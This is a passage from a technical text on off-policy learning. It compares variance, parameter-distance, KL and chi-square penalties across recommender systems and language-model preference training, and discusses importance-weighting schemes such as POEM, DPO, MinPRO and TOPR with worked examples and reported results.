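An estimate of a new policy's value is most reliable when that policy behaves much like the one that produced the log. A learner that maximizes the estimate alone tends to move far from the log, because the estimate is noisiest there and the largest overestimates occur there. Researchers in both fields therefore subtract a penalty. Recommender researchers have penalized the variance of the estimate or the distance from the logging policy's parameters, while preference training normally penalizes the KL divergence from the reference model.

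### Penalizing the variance of the estimate

Suppose the invented shop is choosing between its current policy, the target policy from the earlier example, and a policy that always shows the scarf. Their true values are 0.19, 0.22 and 0.30. IPS is right on average for all three but not equally precise. The weighted click from a single row has a standard deviation of 0.39 under the current policy, 0.61 under the target policy and 1.19 under the scarf policy, where each scarf click counts as five.

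Swaminathan and Joachims built counterfactual risk minimization on this difference. Let $u_i=w_i r_i$ be the weighted reward of row $i$, with rewards between 0 and 1 and any weight above a limit $M$ cut down to $M$. (They work with losses between −1 and 0, which amounts to the same thing.) Their theorem gives a lower limit on the value of every policy in a class at once, with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

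$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar u\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{18\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(u)\,Q}{n}}\;-\;\frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1},\qquad Q=\log\frac{10\,N}{\gamma}$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average of the $u_i$, and $N$ is a covering number, roughly the number of policies in the class that give clearly different results on a log of this size.

The proof starts with one fixed policy. An average of bounded quantities is unlikely to be far from its true mean if their variance is small. The true variance is unknown, so the proof uses an inequality that holds with the sample variance. It then covers the whole class with $N$ representative policies and adds up the chances that the inequality fails for each one, which introduces $\log N$. Cutting large weights doesn't invalidate the result, because it can only lower the estimate when rewards are never negative.

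CRM keeps the parts of this limit that vary from policy to policy and chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\bar u(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(u)}{n}}.$$

If the estimates and variances equal their averages, then with $\lambda=2$ and 100 rows the current policy scores 0.11, the target policy 0.10 and the scarf policy 0.06, so the shop keeps its current policy. With 10,000 rows, the penalties are ten times smaller and the scores are 0.18, 0.21 and 0.28, so the shop switches to the scarf policy.

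The theorem justifies the form of the penalty much better than its size. Even for a single policy and 95% confidence, $Q$ is about 5.3. With 100 rows and $M=5$, the last term alone is then about 4, although no policy's value can exceed 1. In practice, Swaminathan and Joachims chose $\lambda$ using held-out rows.

Their algorithm, Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models (POEM), applies CRM to policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a list of features. A standard deviation doesn't split into one term per row, so a program can't minimize it a few rows at a time. POEM therefore replaces it with an upper bound that does split, $A\sum u_i+B\sum u_i^2+C$. The bound comes from replacing concave functions with their tangent lines, which lie above them. The square root is concave, and so is the negative squared mean inside the variance. The bound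 is exact at the current parameters, and POEM recomputes $A$, $B$ and $C$ after each pass through the log.

To test it, Swaminathan and Joachims took four datasets in which an example can have several labels at once, out of between 4 and 22. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the examples and had it guess labels for the whole training set four times over. The learner was told only how many labels in each guess were wrong. These are the average numbers of wrong labels per test example over ten runs:

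| Policy | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| IPS, no variance penalty | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| trained on the correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

POEM's advantage over IPS is statistically significant on every dataset, but it is large only on TMC, at 22%. These figures come from an optimizer that uses the whole log at every step. With an optimizer that uses small batches, IPS made 1.519 errors on Scene instead of 1.193, a much bigger difference than the penalty makes on that dataset.

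In another test, POEM's gains shrank as the logging policy became less random. When the logging policy was almost deterministic, POEM did no better than that policy's top prediction.

A pilot at the financial company Bloomberg used about 4,000 logged answers to search queries, each with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. POEM improved the feedback by over 30% compared with the existing system, while IPS without the penalty made it 3.5% worse. Both figures are IPS estimates from about 500 test rows, so they are subject to the same noise the penalty is meant to control.

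### Staying close to the logging policy's parameters

*Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (London and Sandler, 2019) derives a different penalty by treating a policy as a random choice among fixed rules. A rule gives each action a score, adds random noise and picks the action with the highest total. With the right kind of noise, this produces the same softmax probabilities as POEM's policies. The learner must fix a distribution $P$ over rules, called the prior, before seeing the data. It then uses the data to learn a second distribution over rules, $Q$.

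The PAC-Bayesian theorem is a general result about learners of this kind, and it charges them for the distance between $Q$ and $P$. A learner that has found a few rules that happen to fit the log will concentrate $Q$ on them, which makes $K=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ large. Translated from losses to rewards, London and Sandler's version says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi_Q)\;\ge\;\hat V_\tau-\sqrt{\frac{2\left(\frac1\tau-\hat V_\tau\right)\left(K+\ln\frac n\delta\right)}{\tau(n-1)}}-\frac{2\left(K+\ln\frac n\delta\right)}{\tau(n-1)},$$

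where $\hat V_\tau$ is the IPS estimate with every propensity below $\tau$ raised to $\tau$.

A prior usually expresses ignorance. But the logging policy existed before the log did, so the theorem allows it as the prior, and a company's current system is normally a better starting point than a random one. Let $P$ be a normal distribution centred on the logging policy's parameters $\theta_0$, and $Q$ a normal distribution centred on the new parameters $\theta$. If their variances in each of $d$ dimensions are $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma^2\le\sigma_0^2$, then

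$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\;\le\;\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{2\sigma_0^2}+\frac d2\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Only the first term depends on where the new policy is. The resulting method maximizes $\hat V_\tau(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$. Ordinary L2 regularization, which penalizes $\|\theta\|^2$, is the special case $\theta_0=0$, and it pulls the policy towards choosing uniformly at random.

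London and Sandler also tried a convex version, which is easier to optimize. It replaces the new policy's probability for each logged action with its logarithm. Since $\log z\le z-1$, this gives a lower bound on the original estimate, up to a constant.

They tested these methods on two sets of labelled images, with 10 categories in Fashion-MNIST and 100 in CIFAR-100. A logging policy trained on 1,000 labelled images guessed a category for each of the others, and the log recorded whether each guess was right. The test accuracy of the learned policies, averaged over ten runs, was as follows:

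| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| logging policy | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| IPS with L2 | 77.8% | 34.8% |
| POEM | 80.6% | 33.4% |
| IPS, staying near the logging policy | 79.6% | 55.5% |
| convex version, staying near the logging policy | 79.8% | 61.4% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the gap between POEM and the two new methods is not statistically significant, and POEM took about 25% longer than the new IPS method. On CIFAR-100, both L2 and POEM ended up worse than the logging policy. Only the new methods were given $\theta_0$, which came from fully labelled images. But when London and Sandler estimated $\theta_0$ from the logged guesses alone, ignoring the rewards, their IPS method still reached 54.6%, using information that was also in POEM's log but that POEM didn't use.

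The advantage over L2 depends on having a decent logging policy. It shrank as London and Sandler made the logging policy more uniform, and L2 performed better when the logging policy was worse than random guessing.

As with CRM, the theorem is more useful as a source of ideas than as a guarantee. With the 59,000 logged images of Fashion-MNIST, $\tau=0.01$ and 95% confidence, the square-root term exceeds 2 even if the learner stays at the prior.

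### From the KL penalty to DPO

Preference training also penalizes a KL divergence, but one between probabilities of outputs rather than between distributions over rules. For a single prompt, the objective is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Finding the best policy takes no calculus. Write the reward as $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and put everything inside one logarithm:

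$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but its values add up to $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z$ gives a genuine distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

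A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The shop can also use this formula, with its current policy as the reference, the true click rates as rewards and $\beta=0.1$. The formula multiplies the jacket's probability of 0.5 by $e^2$, the boots' 0.3 by $e^1$ and the scarf's 0.2 by $e^3$. Dividing by $Z\approx8.53$ gives probabilities of 0.43, 0.10 and 0.47. The value rises from 0.19 to 0.24, and the KL divergence is 0.23.

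DPO runs the calculation backwards and recovers reward differences, in which $Z$ cancels, from the log-ratios. In the shop, $0.1\times[\log(0.433/0.5)-\log(0.471/0.2)]$ gives −0.10, which is indeed the jacket's click rate minus the scarf's. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and choose the one that makes the recorded verdicts most probable under the Bradley–Terry model, which is the same as minimizing the DPO loss. With $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss for a pair is

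$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

A training step makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The step is scaled by a factor that is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving this factor out could make the model's text degenerate.

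The DPO loss has no term that measures KL divergence. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO as including the KL penalty implicitly, with strength $\beta$. This is true of the optimum that the derivation aims at, but finite data can weaken the penalty a great deal. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer one response, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. At $\beta=0.1$, fitting that gap means multiplying the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If the dataset contains the pair only once, as is common, that row doesn't fix the gap at 1, and its loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is how the gap between log-ratios could grow so large in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues.

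Reinforcement learning with a reward model applies the penalty directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the program subtracts $\beta(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at each token of a newly generated response, while the reward usually comes at the end.

### The variance of the weights and the χ²-divergence

When the reference model wrote the logged responses, so that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\mu$, the KL penalty and the variance of importance weights turn out to be closely related. Let $w=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The weights average 1 under the reference policy, so their variance is

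$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]-1=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]-1.$$

The last expectation is the average weight under the *target* policy, known as the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$. The variance of the weights is therefore $C^\pi-1$, which is also the usual (Pearson) χ²-divergence between the two policies. Huang and colleagues define the χ²-divergence with an extra factor of ½, so in their notation $C^\pi=1+2D_{\chi^2}$.

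The KL divergence is the average of $\log w$ under the target policy, and $C^\pi$ is the average of $w$ under the same policy. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}\le\log C^\pi$. A small coverage coefficient therefore guarantees a small KL divergence, but the coefficient can still be large when the KL divergence is small.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the new policy gives each 0.5. Then

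$$\mathrm{KL}=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx1.61,\qquad C^\pi=\frac{0.5^2}{0.99}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.01}\approx25.3.$$

The shop's scarf policy has a KL divergence of $\log5\approx1.61$ from the current policy, almost the same as in the first case, but its coverage coefficient is only 5. A KL penalty is nearly the same for both changes. The variance of the weights is 24.3 in the first case and 4 for the scarf policy, so estimating the average weight with the same precision would take about six times as many rows in the first case.

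Coverage matters to methods without importance weights as well. Huang and colleagues prove that it limits how badly a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. The heart of the argument is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $e(y)$ is the reward model's error on a response, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w|e|]\le\sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

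(Their version compares pairs of responses, because a preference-trained reward model is only meaningful up to an additive constant.) In the two-response example, a reward model could be exactly right about the common response and wrong by 1 about the rare one. Its average squared error on the reference model's responses would be only 0.01, but its average error under the new policy would be 0.5, just under the maximum the inequality allows.

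CRM's penalty is not quite the same, because it uses the variance of weight times reward. For the shop, the quantities compare as follows:

| Policy | KL | Variance of weights | Variance of weight × click |
|---|---|---|---|
| current policy | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| target policy | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| always the scarf | 1.61 | 4 | 1.41 |

CRM penalizes even the current policy, whose weights are all 1, because clicks are random. It penalizes the scarf policy less than the variance of its weights would suggest, since most scarf rows have no click and contribute zero. For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of weight times reward is at most $C^\pi$, so a χ² penalty is a conservative substitute for CRM's. If every reward were 1, the variance of weight times reward would equal the variance of the weights.

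Some of these links are in the literature. *Neural Importance Sampling* (2018), a paper on estimating integrals by random sampling, shows that minimizing the variance of importance weights means minimizing the Pearson χ²-divergence. Huang and colleagues state the relation between coverage and χ². They credit as their inspiration earlier contextual-bandit research that penalized the average of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under the new policy. For the reference policy itself, this average equals the number of possible outputs, which is harmless for a shop with three items but so large for text that the penalty is useless. London and Sandler connect their own penalty with variance regularization, since staying near the logging policy is one way to keep the variance low. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success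 of some language-model objectives without importance weights to the more conservative policies they implicitly target. The comparison between POEM's variance and the coverage coefficient of a language model follows from the algebra above rather than from any of these papers.

Recommender researchers have also tried $C^\pi$ itself as a penalty. Wu and Wang (2018) added a term proportional to $\sqrt{C^\pi/n}$ to the IPS loss. They estimated it with two competing neural networks, which give only a lower bound on the divergence. Bakker, Gupta and Oosterhuis (2024), in *A Simpler Alternative to Variational Regularized Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, could not reproduce the good results. They trained policies only to minimize the divergence, which should reproduce the logging policy, but the competing networks failed to do so on every dataset. They also found a bug in the published code. Calculating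 $C^\pi$ directly for each logged context worked much better, but requires the logging policy's probability for every action, not just the logged one. On a simulated problem with 25 actions, the direct penalty and CRM both did about as well as IPS without any penalty, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

### What each penalty tolerates

The KL penalty tolerates very large importance weights. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $Z$ is at least 1, and the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

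$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}\le e^{R/\beta}.$$

The ratio comes close to this limit when a response has the top reward and nearly everything else the reference model writes has a reward near zero.

Now add Huang and colleagues' χ²-divergence to the KL divergence, with the same $\beta$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives $w+\log w=(r-c)/\beta$, where $c$ is the same for every response to the prompt. Compare the response with the largest weight, $w_1$, with the one that has the smallest, $w_2$:

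$$(w_1-w_2)+\log\frac{w_1}{w_2}=\frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}\le\frac R\beta$$

The logarithm is not negative, and $w_2$ is at most 1 because the weights average 1, so $w_1\le1+R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the largest weight is at most 11 instead of about 22,000.

One might object that a KL penalty with a larger $\beta$ would do the same job. It wouldn't, as two prompts with two possible responses each can show. In both, one response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. For the first prompt, the reference model gives the better response a probability of 1%, and for the second 50%. Solving the equations gives these probabilities for the better response after training:

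| Penalty | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| KL, β = 0.446 | 8.7% | 90.4% |
| KL and χ², β = 0.1 | 8.7% | over 99.9% |

The stronger KL penalty restricts both the rare response and the common one, even though there is plenty of data for the common one. The combined penalty restricts only the rare response, but if that response really is better, the policy misses most of the available gain. Huang and colleagues use the combined penalty in χPO, their variant of DPO.

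The difference is clearest for outputs that are very rare under the reference model. Suppose a new policy gives a probability of 0.001 to a response that the reference model gives a probability of one in a billion. This response adds about 0.014 to the KL divergence but 1,000 to the coverage coefficient.

POEM would probably miss it too. It estimates variance from the rows in the log, and a log of 10,000 rows has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing such a response. POEM also does not penalize giving more probability to outputs whose logged rewards were all zero. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018), an earlier version of London and Sandler's paper, notes that staying near the logging policy is not the only way to reduce variance. In the extreme, a policy that never chooses the logged outputs has an estimated variance of zero. Its estimated value is also zero, so POEM would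 choose it only if the penalty pushed every other policy's score below zero, and Swaminathan and Joachims warn against setting $\lambda$ that high.

London and Sandler's penalty is stricter. For softmax policies whose feature vectors have length at most $B$, no importance weight can exceed $e^{2B\|\theta-\theta_0\|}$, even for outputs missing from the log. If $B=1$ and the parameters move a distance of 1, this limit is about 7.4. However, the penalty also applies to changes that don't affect the policy, such as raising the scores of all items equally. Their bound also contains the factor $1/\tau$, which accounts for the largest weights that truncated propensities can produce. The usual preference-training objective has a KL term but no equivalent factor.

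### Penalties on long texts

The KL penalty is practical for language models because it allows large importance weights. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of per-token divergences, averaged over responses that the trained model writes, whereas importance weights multiply across tokens. If the coverage coefficient is 1.01 at every token, the coefficient for a 500-token response is $1.01^{500}\approx145$, while the KL divergence is only about 2.5 if the changes at each token are small and evenly spread.

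*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the exact χ²-divergence for token sequences. Each token's term is multiplied by the square of the importance weight of all the tokens before it, so a few unusual beginnings can dominate the total and make the penalty unstable. The paper suggests dropping these weights and adding up the per-token divergences. It proves that driving this simpler sum to zero also drives the exact divergence to zero. This result is useful when the goal is to match a distribution. In preference training, however, the new model is supposed to differ from the reference, so the sum stays above zero and the result gives little indication of how large the exact divergence might be.

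All these comparisons also assume that the reference model wrote the data. If GPT-4 wrote the responses instead, a policy can stay close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and still write mostly responses that no annotator has judged. When the model that produced the responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred responses. London and Sandler similarly estimated $\theta_0$ from logged guesses, but they used all the guesses, right and wrong. A model fitted only to the preferred responses is likely to give the rejected ones too little probability, even though annotators judged those as well.

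## Choosing importance weights or a KL-based update

A KL penalty determines which policy is best, but training still has to reach that policy in many small steps. If the log comes from another policy, the gradient estimated at each step is biased. Importance weights correct this bias, but on long texts they are so noisy that many developers drop them and rely on a KL penalty instead. Under certain conditions, the penalty makes the weights unnecessary.

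### The importance-weighted gradient

Suppose a policy has adjustable parameters. The gradient of its value is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the value fastest. For one context,

$$\nabla V(\pi)=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y),$$

because $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs. A program can therefore draw an output, find the direction that makes it more likely, and move in that direction in proportion to the reward. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. If the outputs come from a log instead, multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ gives

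$$\nabla V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,w(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big],\qquad w=\frac{\pi}{\mu}.$$

Leaving out $w$ changes which policy training produces. The unweighted average is the gradient of $\sum_y\mu(y)\,r(y)\log\pi(y)$, which is largest when $\pi$ is proportional to $\mu r$. In the invented shop, that policy shows the jacket 52.6% of the time, the boots 15.8% and the scarf 31.6%. The jacket is shown most only because the old policy showed it so often. The policy's value is 0.216, compared with 0.30 for always showing the scarf.

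Chen and colleagues simulated a more extreme case with ten items, where item $i$ has reward $i$ and the logging policy chooses it with probability $(11-i)/55$, so the worst items appear most often. Without importance weights, the learned probabilities are proportional to $i(11-i)$, so items 5 and 6 get 13.6% each and the best item, item 10, gets 4.5%. With the weights, training converged on item 10.

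### Weights in YouTube's recommender

In the live YouTube system, the reward for recommending a video adds up the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. The exact weight therefore contains a ratio for every later recommendation, and another for how often each policy would have brought the user to this point. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the recommendation itself, which adds some bias but removes a lot of noise. They also cap that ratio at $e^3$, or about 20.

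YouTube shows many videos at once, so the most probable video doesn't need all the probability. If the page consists of $K$ independent draws with duplicates removed, a video appears with probability $\alpha=1-(1-\pi)^K$. Chen and colleagues assume that a user responds to at most one video on the page, and that its reward doesn't depend on the others. The quantity to maximize is then $\sum_y\alpha(y)r(y)$, and the chain rule multiplies each row's gradient by

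$$\frac{\partial\alpha}{\partial\pi}=K(1-\pi)^{K-1}.$$

With $K=16$, this factor is 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, 3.3 at 10% and 0.0005 at 50%. Training stops raising a video's probability once the video is almost certain to be on the page, which leaves probability for other videos.

In a second simulation, two of ten items had rewards of 10 and 9, the other eight had a reward of 1, and the page showed two items. The ordinary correction gave nearly all the probability to the best item. At the optimum of the top-2 objective, the two good items have probabilities of 10/19 and 9/19, or about 53% and 47%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a split of roughly 60 to 40, based on the plotted result, so the simulation may have stopped slightly before reaching the optimum.

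Live tests on YouTube supported the ordinary correction only modestly. It nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most-suggested videos and raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, but viewing time did not change significantly. Adding the top-$K$ factor raised viewing time by 0.85%. In later tests against the system with $K=16$, returning to $K=1$ reduced viewing time by 0.66%, and raising the cap from $e^3$ to $e^5$ (about 148) reduced it by 0.52%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the looser cap let the policy overfit to a few logged choices whose rewards were high by chance. Each version became the control for the next, so, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, the gains cannot be added.

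Recommenders that optimize whole sessions can keep a few more ratios. The music recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* did best with up to ten. Its doubly robust estimate of the reward per session was 0.613 without weights, 0.625 with one ratio, 0.631 with ten and 0.630 with fifteen. These differences are small, and the evaluation used only logged data and a learned model of listeners.

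The best cap in the music experiment was 0.5. The new policy starts as a copy of the estimated logging policy, so every weight starts at 1 and the cap cuts it to 0.5. Dividing by the sum of the weights then cancels the cut. The correction has an effect only when the new policy becomes less than half as likely as the estimated logging policy to play a logged run of tracks. It then makes that run count for less, and it hardly ever makes a run count for more.

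### Why length matters

For text, the importance weight is the product of the per-token ratios. A ratio of 1.02 at each of 500 tokens multiplies to about 20,000, and a ratio of 0.98 to about 0.00004. At 1.02 per token, a response passes YouTube's cap of 20 after 152 tokens. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) reports that the solutions reasoning models write often exceed 10,000 tokens. At that length, a coverage coefficient of 1.01 per token multiplies to about $10^{43}$. A cap keeps such weights from ruining the model, but most of them end up at the cap or near zero.

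Developers therefore usually weight each token by its own ratio $\rho_t$, the probability of that token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that this is a biased approximation, although in classical theory it is still guaranteed to improve the policy while the two policies are close. The token ratio leaves out how likely the current policy was to write the text before that token. If it would almost never have written that text, the token it would choose next hardly matters.

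Lei and colleagues prove that the exact weight for a token is the *prefix ratio*, the product of the ratios up to and including that token. Since the product is as unstable as the full weight, their method MinPRO (minimum prefix ratio) multiplies the token's ratio by the smallest ratio before it. For a response of four tokens with ratios of 1.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.3, the choices give these weights:

| Weight | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token | 4th token |
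|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole sequence | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| token only | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| prefix | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| MinPRO | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The current policy would rarely generate the second token. The token ratio lowers only that token's weight, whereas the prefix ratio and MinPRO also keep the weights of later tokens low.

Under the theorem, the prefix ratio is exact if each token's *advantage*, meaning how much better than average the outcome is after that token, is measured under the current policy. Practical training doesn't meet this condition, because the advantage comes from the final reward of a response that the older policy finished. Correcting for this would also require the later tokens' ratios, and so the full sequence weight. The music recommender does the opposite, dropping the earlier ratios and keeping some of the later ones.

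To see how much the weights matter, Lei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 maths problems, using solutions that an earlier version of the model had written. All the methods compared here are relatives of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO drops tokens whose ratios fall outside a narrow range in the direction of the update. CISPO keeps those tokens and only caps their weights. GSPO uses one length-adjusted ratio for the whole response. The figures are average accuracies over seven sets of problems:

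| Method | Solutions 0–15 updates old | Solutions 64–79 updates old |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token ratio, drops tokens | 57.8% | 47.0% |
| GSPO, one ratio per response | 59.2% | 48.2% |
| CISPO, token ratio, capped | 58.7% | 56.6% |
| full prefix ratio, capped | not reported | 52.7% |
| MinPRO, capped | 59.3% | 58.3% |

The choice hardly matters when the solutions are nearly fresh. With old ones, the theoretically exact prefix ratio did worse than the plain token ratio under the same cap, because its noise outweighed the bias it removed. GRPO scored nearly ten points below CISPO, although both use the token ratio. This fits the view of Yao and colleagues that how GRPO restricts updates matters much more than its importance weights. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same problems, so the small gaps are weak evidence of real differences.

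MinPRO is only approximately free of the length bias of a long product, because the smallest of many ratios tends to fall as the text gets longer. Lei and colleagues present it as free of this bias. If the logarithms of the ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest of 100 ratios is typically about 0.78 and the smallest of 10,000 about 0.68. This distortion is minor compared with $10^{43}$.

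### Good and bad responses

Rewards for a maths solution are often 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Negative rewards make REINFORCE dangerous without importance weights. It increases $\log\pi$ for a right solution, which can't rise above zero, and decreases it for a wrong one, which has no lower limit. Training can therefore keep improving the objective forever by making an already improbable solution even less probable. This is rarely a problem when a model trains on its own fresh samples, because improbable solutions rarely come up, but in a fixed log they come up in every pass.

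Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, set the common remedies side by side. Each method multiplies the reward and the gradient of $\log\pi$ by some factor that depends on the importance weight $w$. Truncation cuts any weight above 1 down to 1. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method mentioned earlier, maximizes

$$\min\big(w\,r,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,r\big),$$

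where "clip" moves $w$ to the nearer end of the range if it lies outside. Once the clipped term is the smaller one, its value is constant and the gradient is zero. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) gives right responses a factor of 1 and truncates the weights of wrong ones. The factors at two values of $w$ are as follows:

| Method | Right, w = 0.1 | Right, w = 10 | Wrong, w = 0.1 | Wrong, w = 10 |
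|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| full importance weights | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| truncated weights | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Truncated importance weights are safe, but they slow learning because a correct solution that the model rarely writes gets a small weight. The model therefore learns little from the solutions it most needs. TOPR gives those solutions full weight and reduces the weight of a wrong solution as it becomes less likely.

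PPO stops learning from right solutions that have become 20% more likely and from wrong ones that have become 20% less likely. (Le Roux and colleagues write that its gradient vanishes everywhere outside this 20% range, but in their formula it vanishes on only one side for each kind of response.) Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) add in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that clipping can't undo a step that went too far. At the first step all ratios are 1, so nothing is clipped. If that step is large, clipping only switches off further gradients.

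TOPR's factors are based on the inequality $1+\log w\le w$. Replacing $w$ with $1+\log w$ for right responses gives a lower bound on the IPS estimate, much as London and Sandler's convex objective does. For wrong responses, the minus sign makes this an upper bound, which training could raise without limit. TOPR therefore uses $w$ itself below 1, because $-w$ can't exceed zero. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this keeps the objective bounded, and that any positive minimum weight on wrong responses would make it unbounded.

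Their experiments use two collections of maths problems, GSM8K (7,473 training problems at primary-school level) and MATH (7,500 from school competitions). The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem and 32 to each MATH problem, and a program checked the final answers. Each method then trained the model for one pass over this fixed set of solutions, without a KL penalty or a baseline. During training, the model moved further from the policy that had written the solutions.

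On GSM8K, REINFORCE without weights improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's outputs lacked the phrase that introduces the answer. PPO soon stopped improving. DPO, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions, did better than both but ended well below TOPR. Training with TOPR on only the right solutions was stable but produced a clearly less accurate model than training on both right and wrong ones. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy.

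The comparison disadvantages some methods more than others. Developers normally use REINFORCE and PPO with fresh samples and often with a KL penalty, both of which were deliberately left out of this test. The PPO formula of Le Roux and colleagues also clips the ratio for the whole response, which leaves the clipping range much sooner than the ratio for a single token.

Le Roux and colleagues also compared TOPR with untruncated importance weights. The two did equally well at first, but with untruncated weights the gradients kept growing during training, and a general limit on the size of each step masked this growth. When they raised that limit from 1 to 100 and used a set in which 60% of the solutions were wrong, TOPR still improved on the starting model. With untruncated weights, the share of bad solutions rose from 12% before training to 31% after.

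TOPR suits right-or-wrong rewards better than clicks. If the policy is flexible enough, its optimum under TOPR puts all the probability on right responses, in the same proportions as the logging policy produced them. This loses no reward, because all right responses are worth the same. But if a shop counts a click as 1 and no click as 0, no row has a negative reward, and TOPR becomes the unweighted gradient that left the jacket on top.

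### When the best policy is a resting point

A minimal requirement for any of these updates is that training should stay at the best policy if it ever gets there. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, work out which updates meet it. They consider updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,\omega(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big],$$

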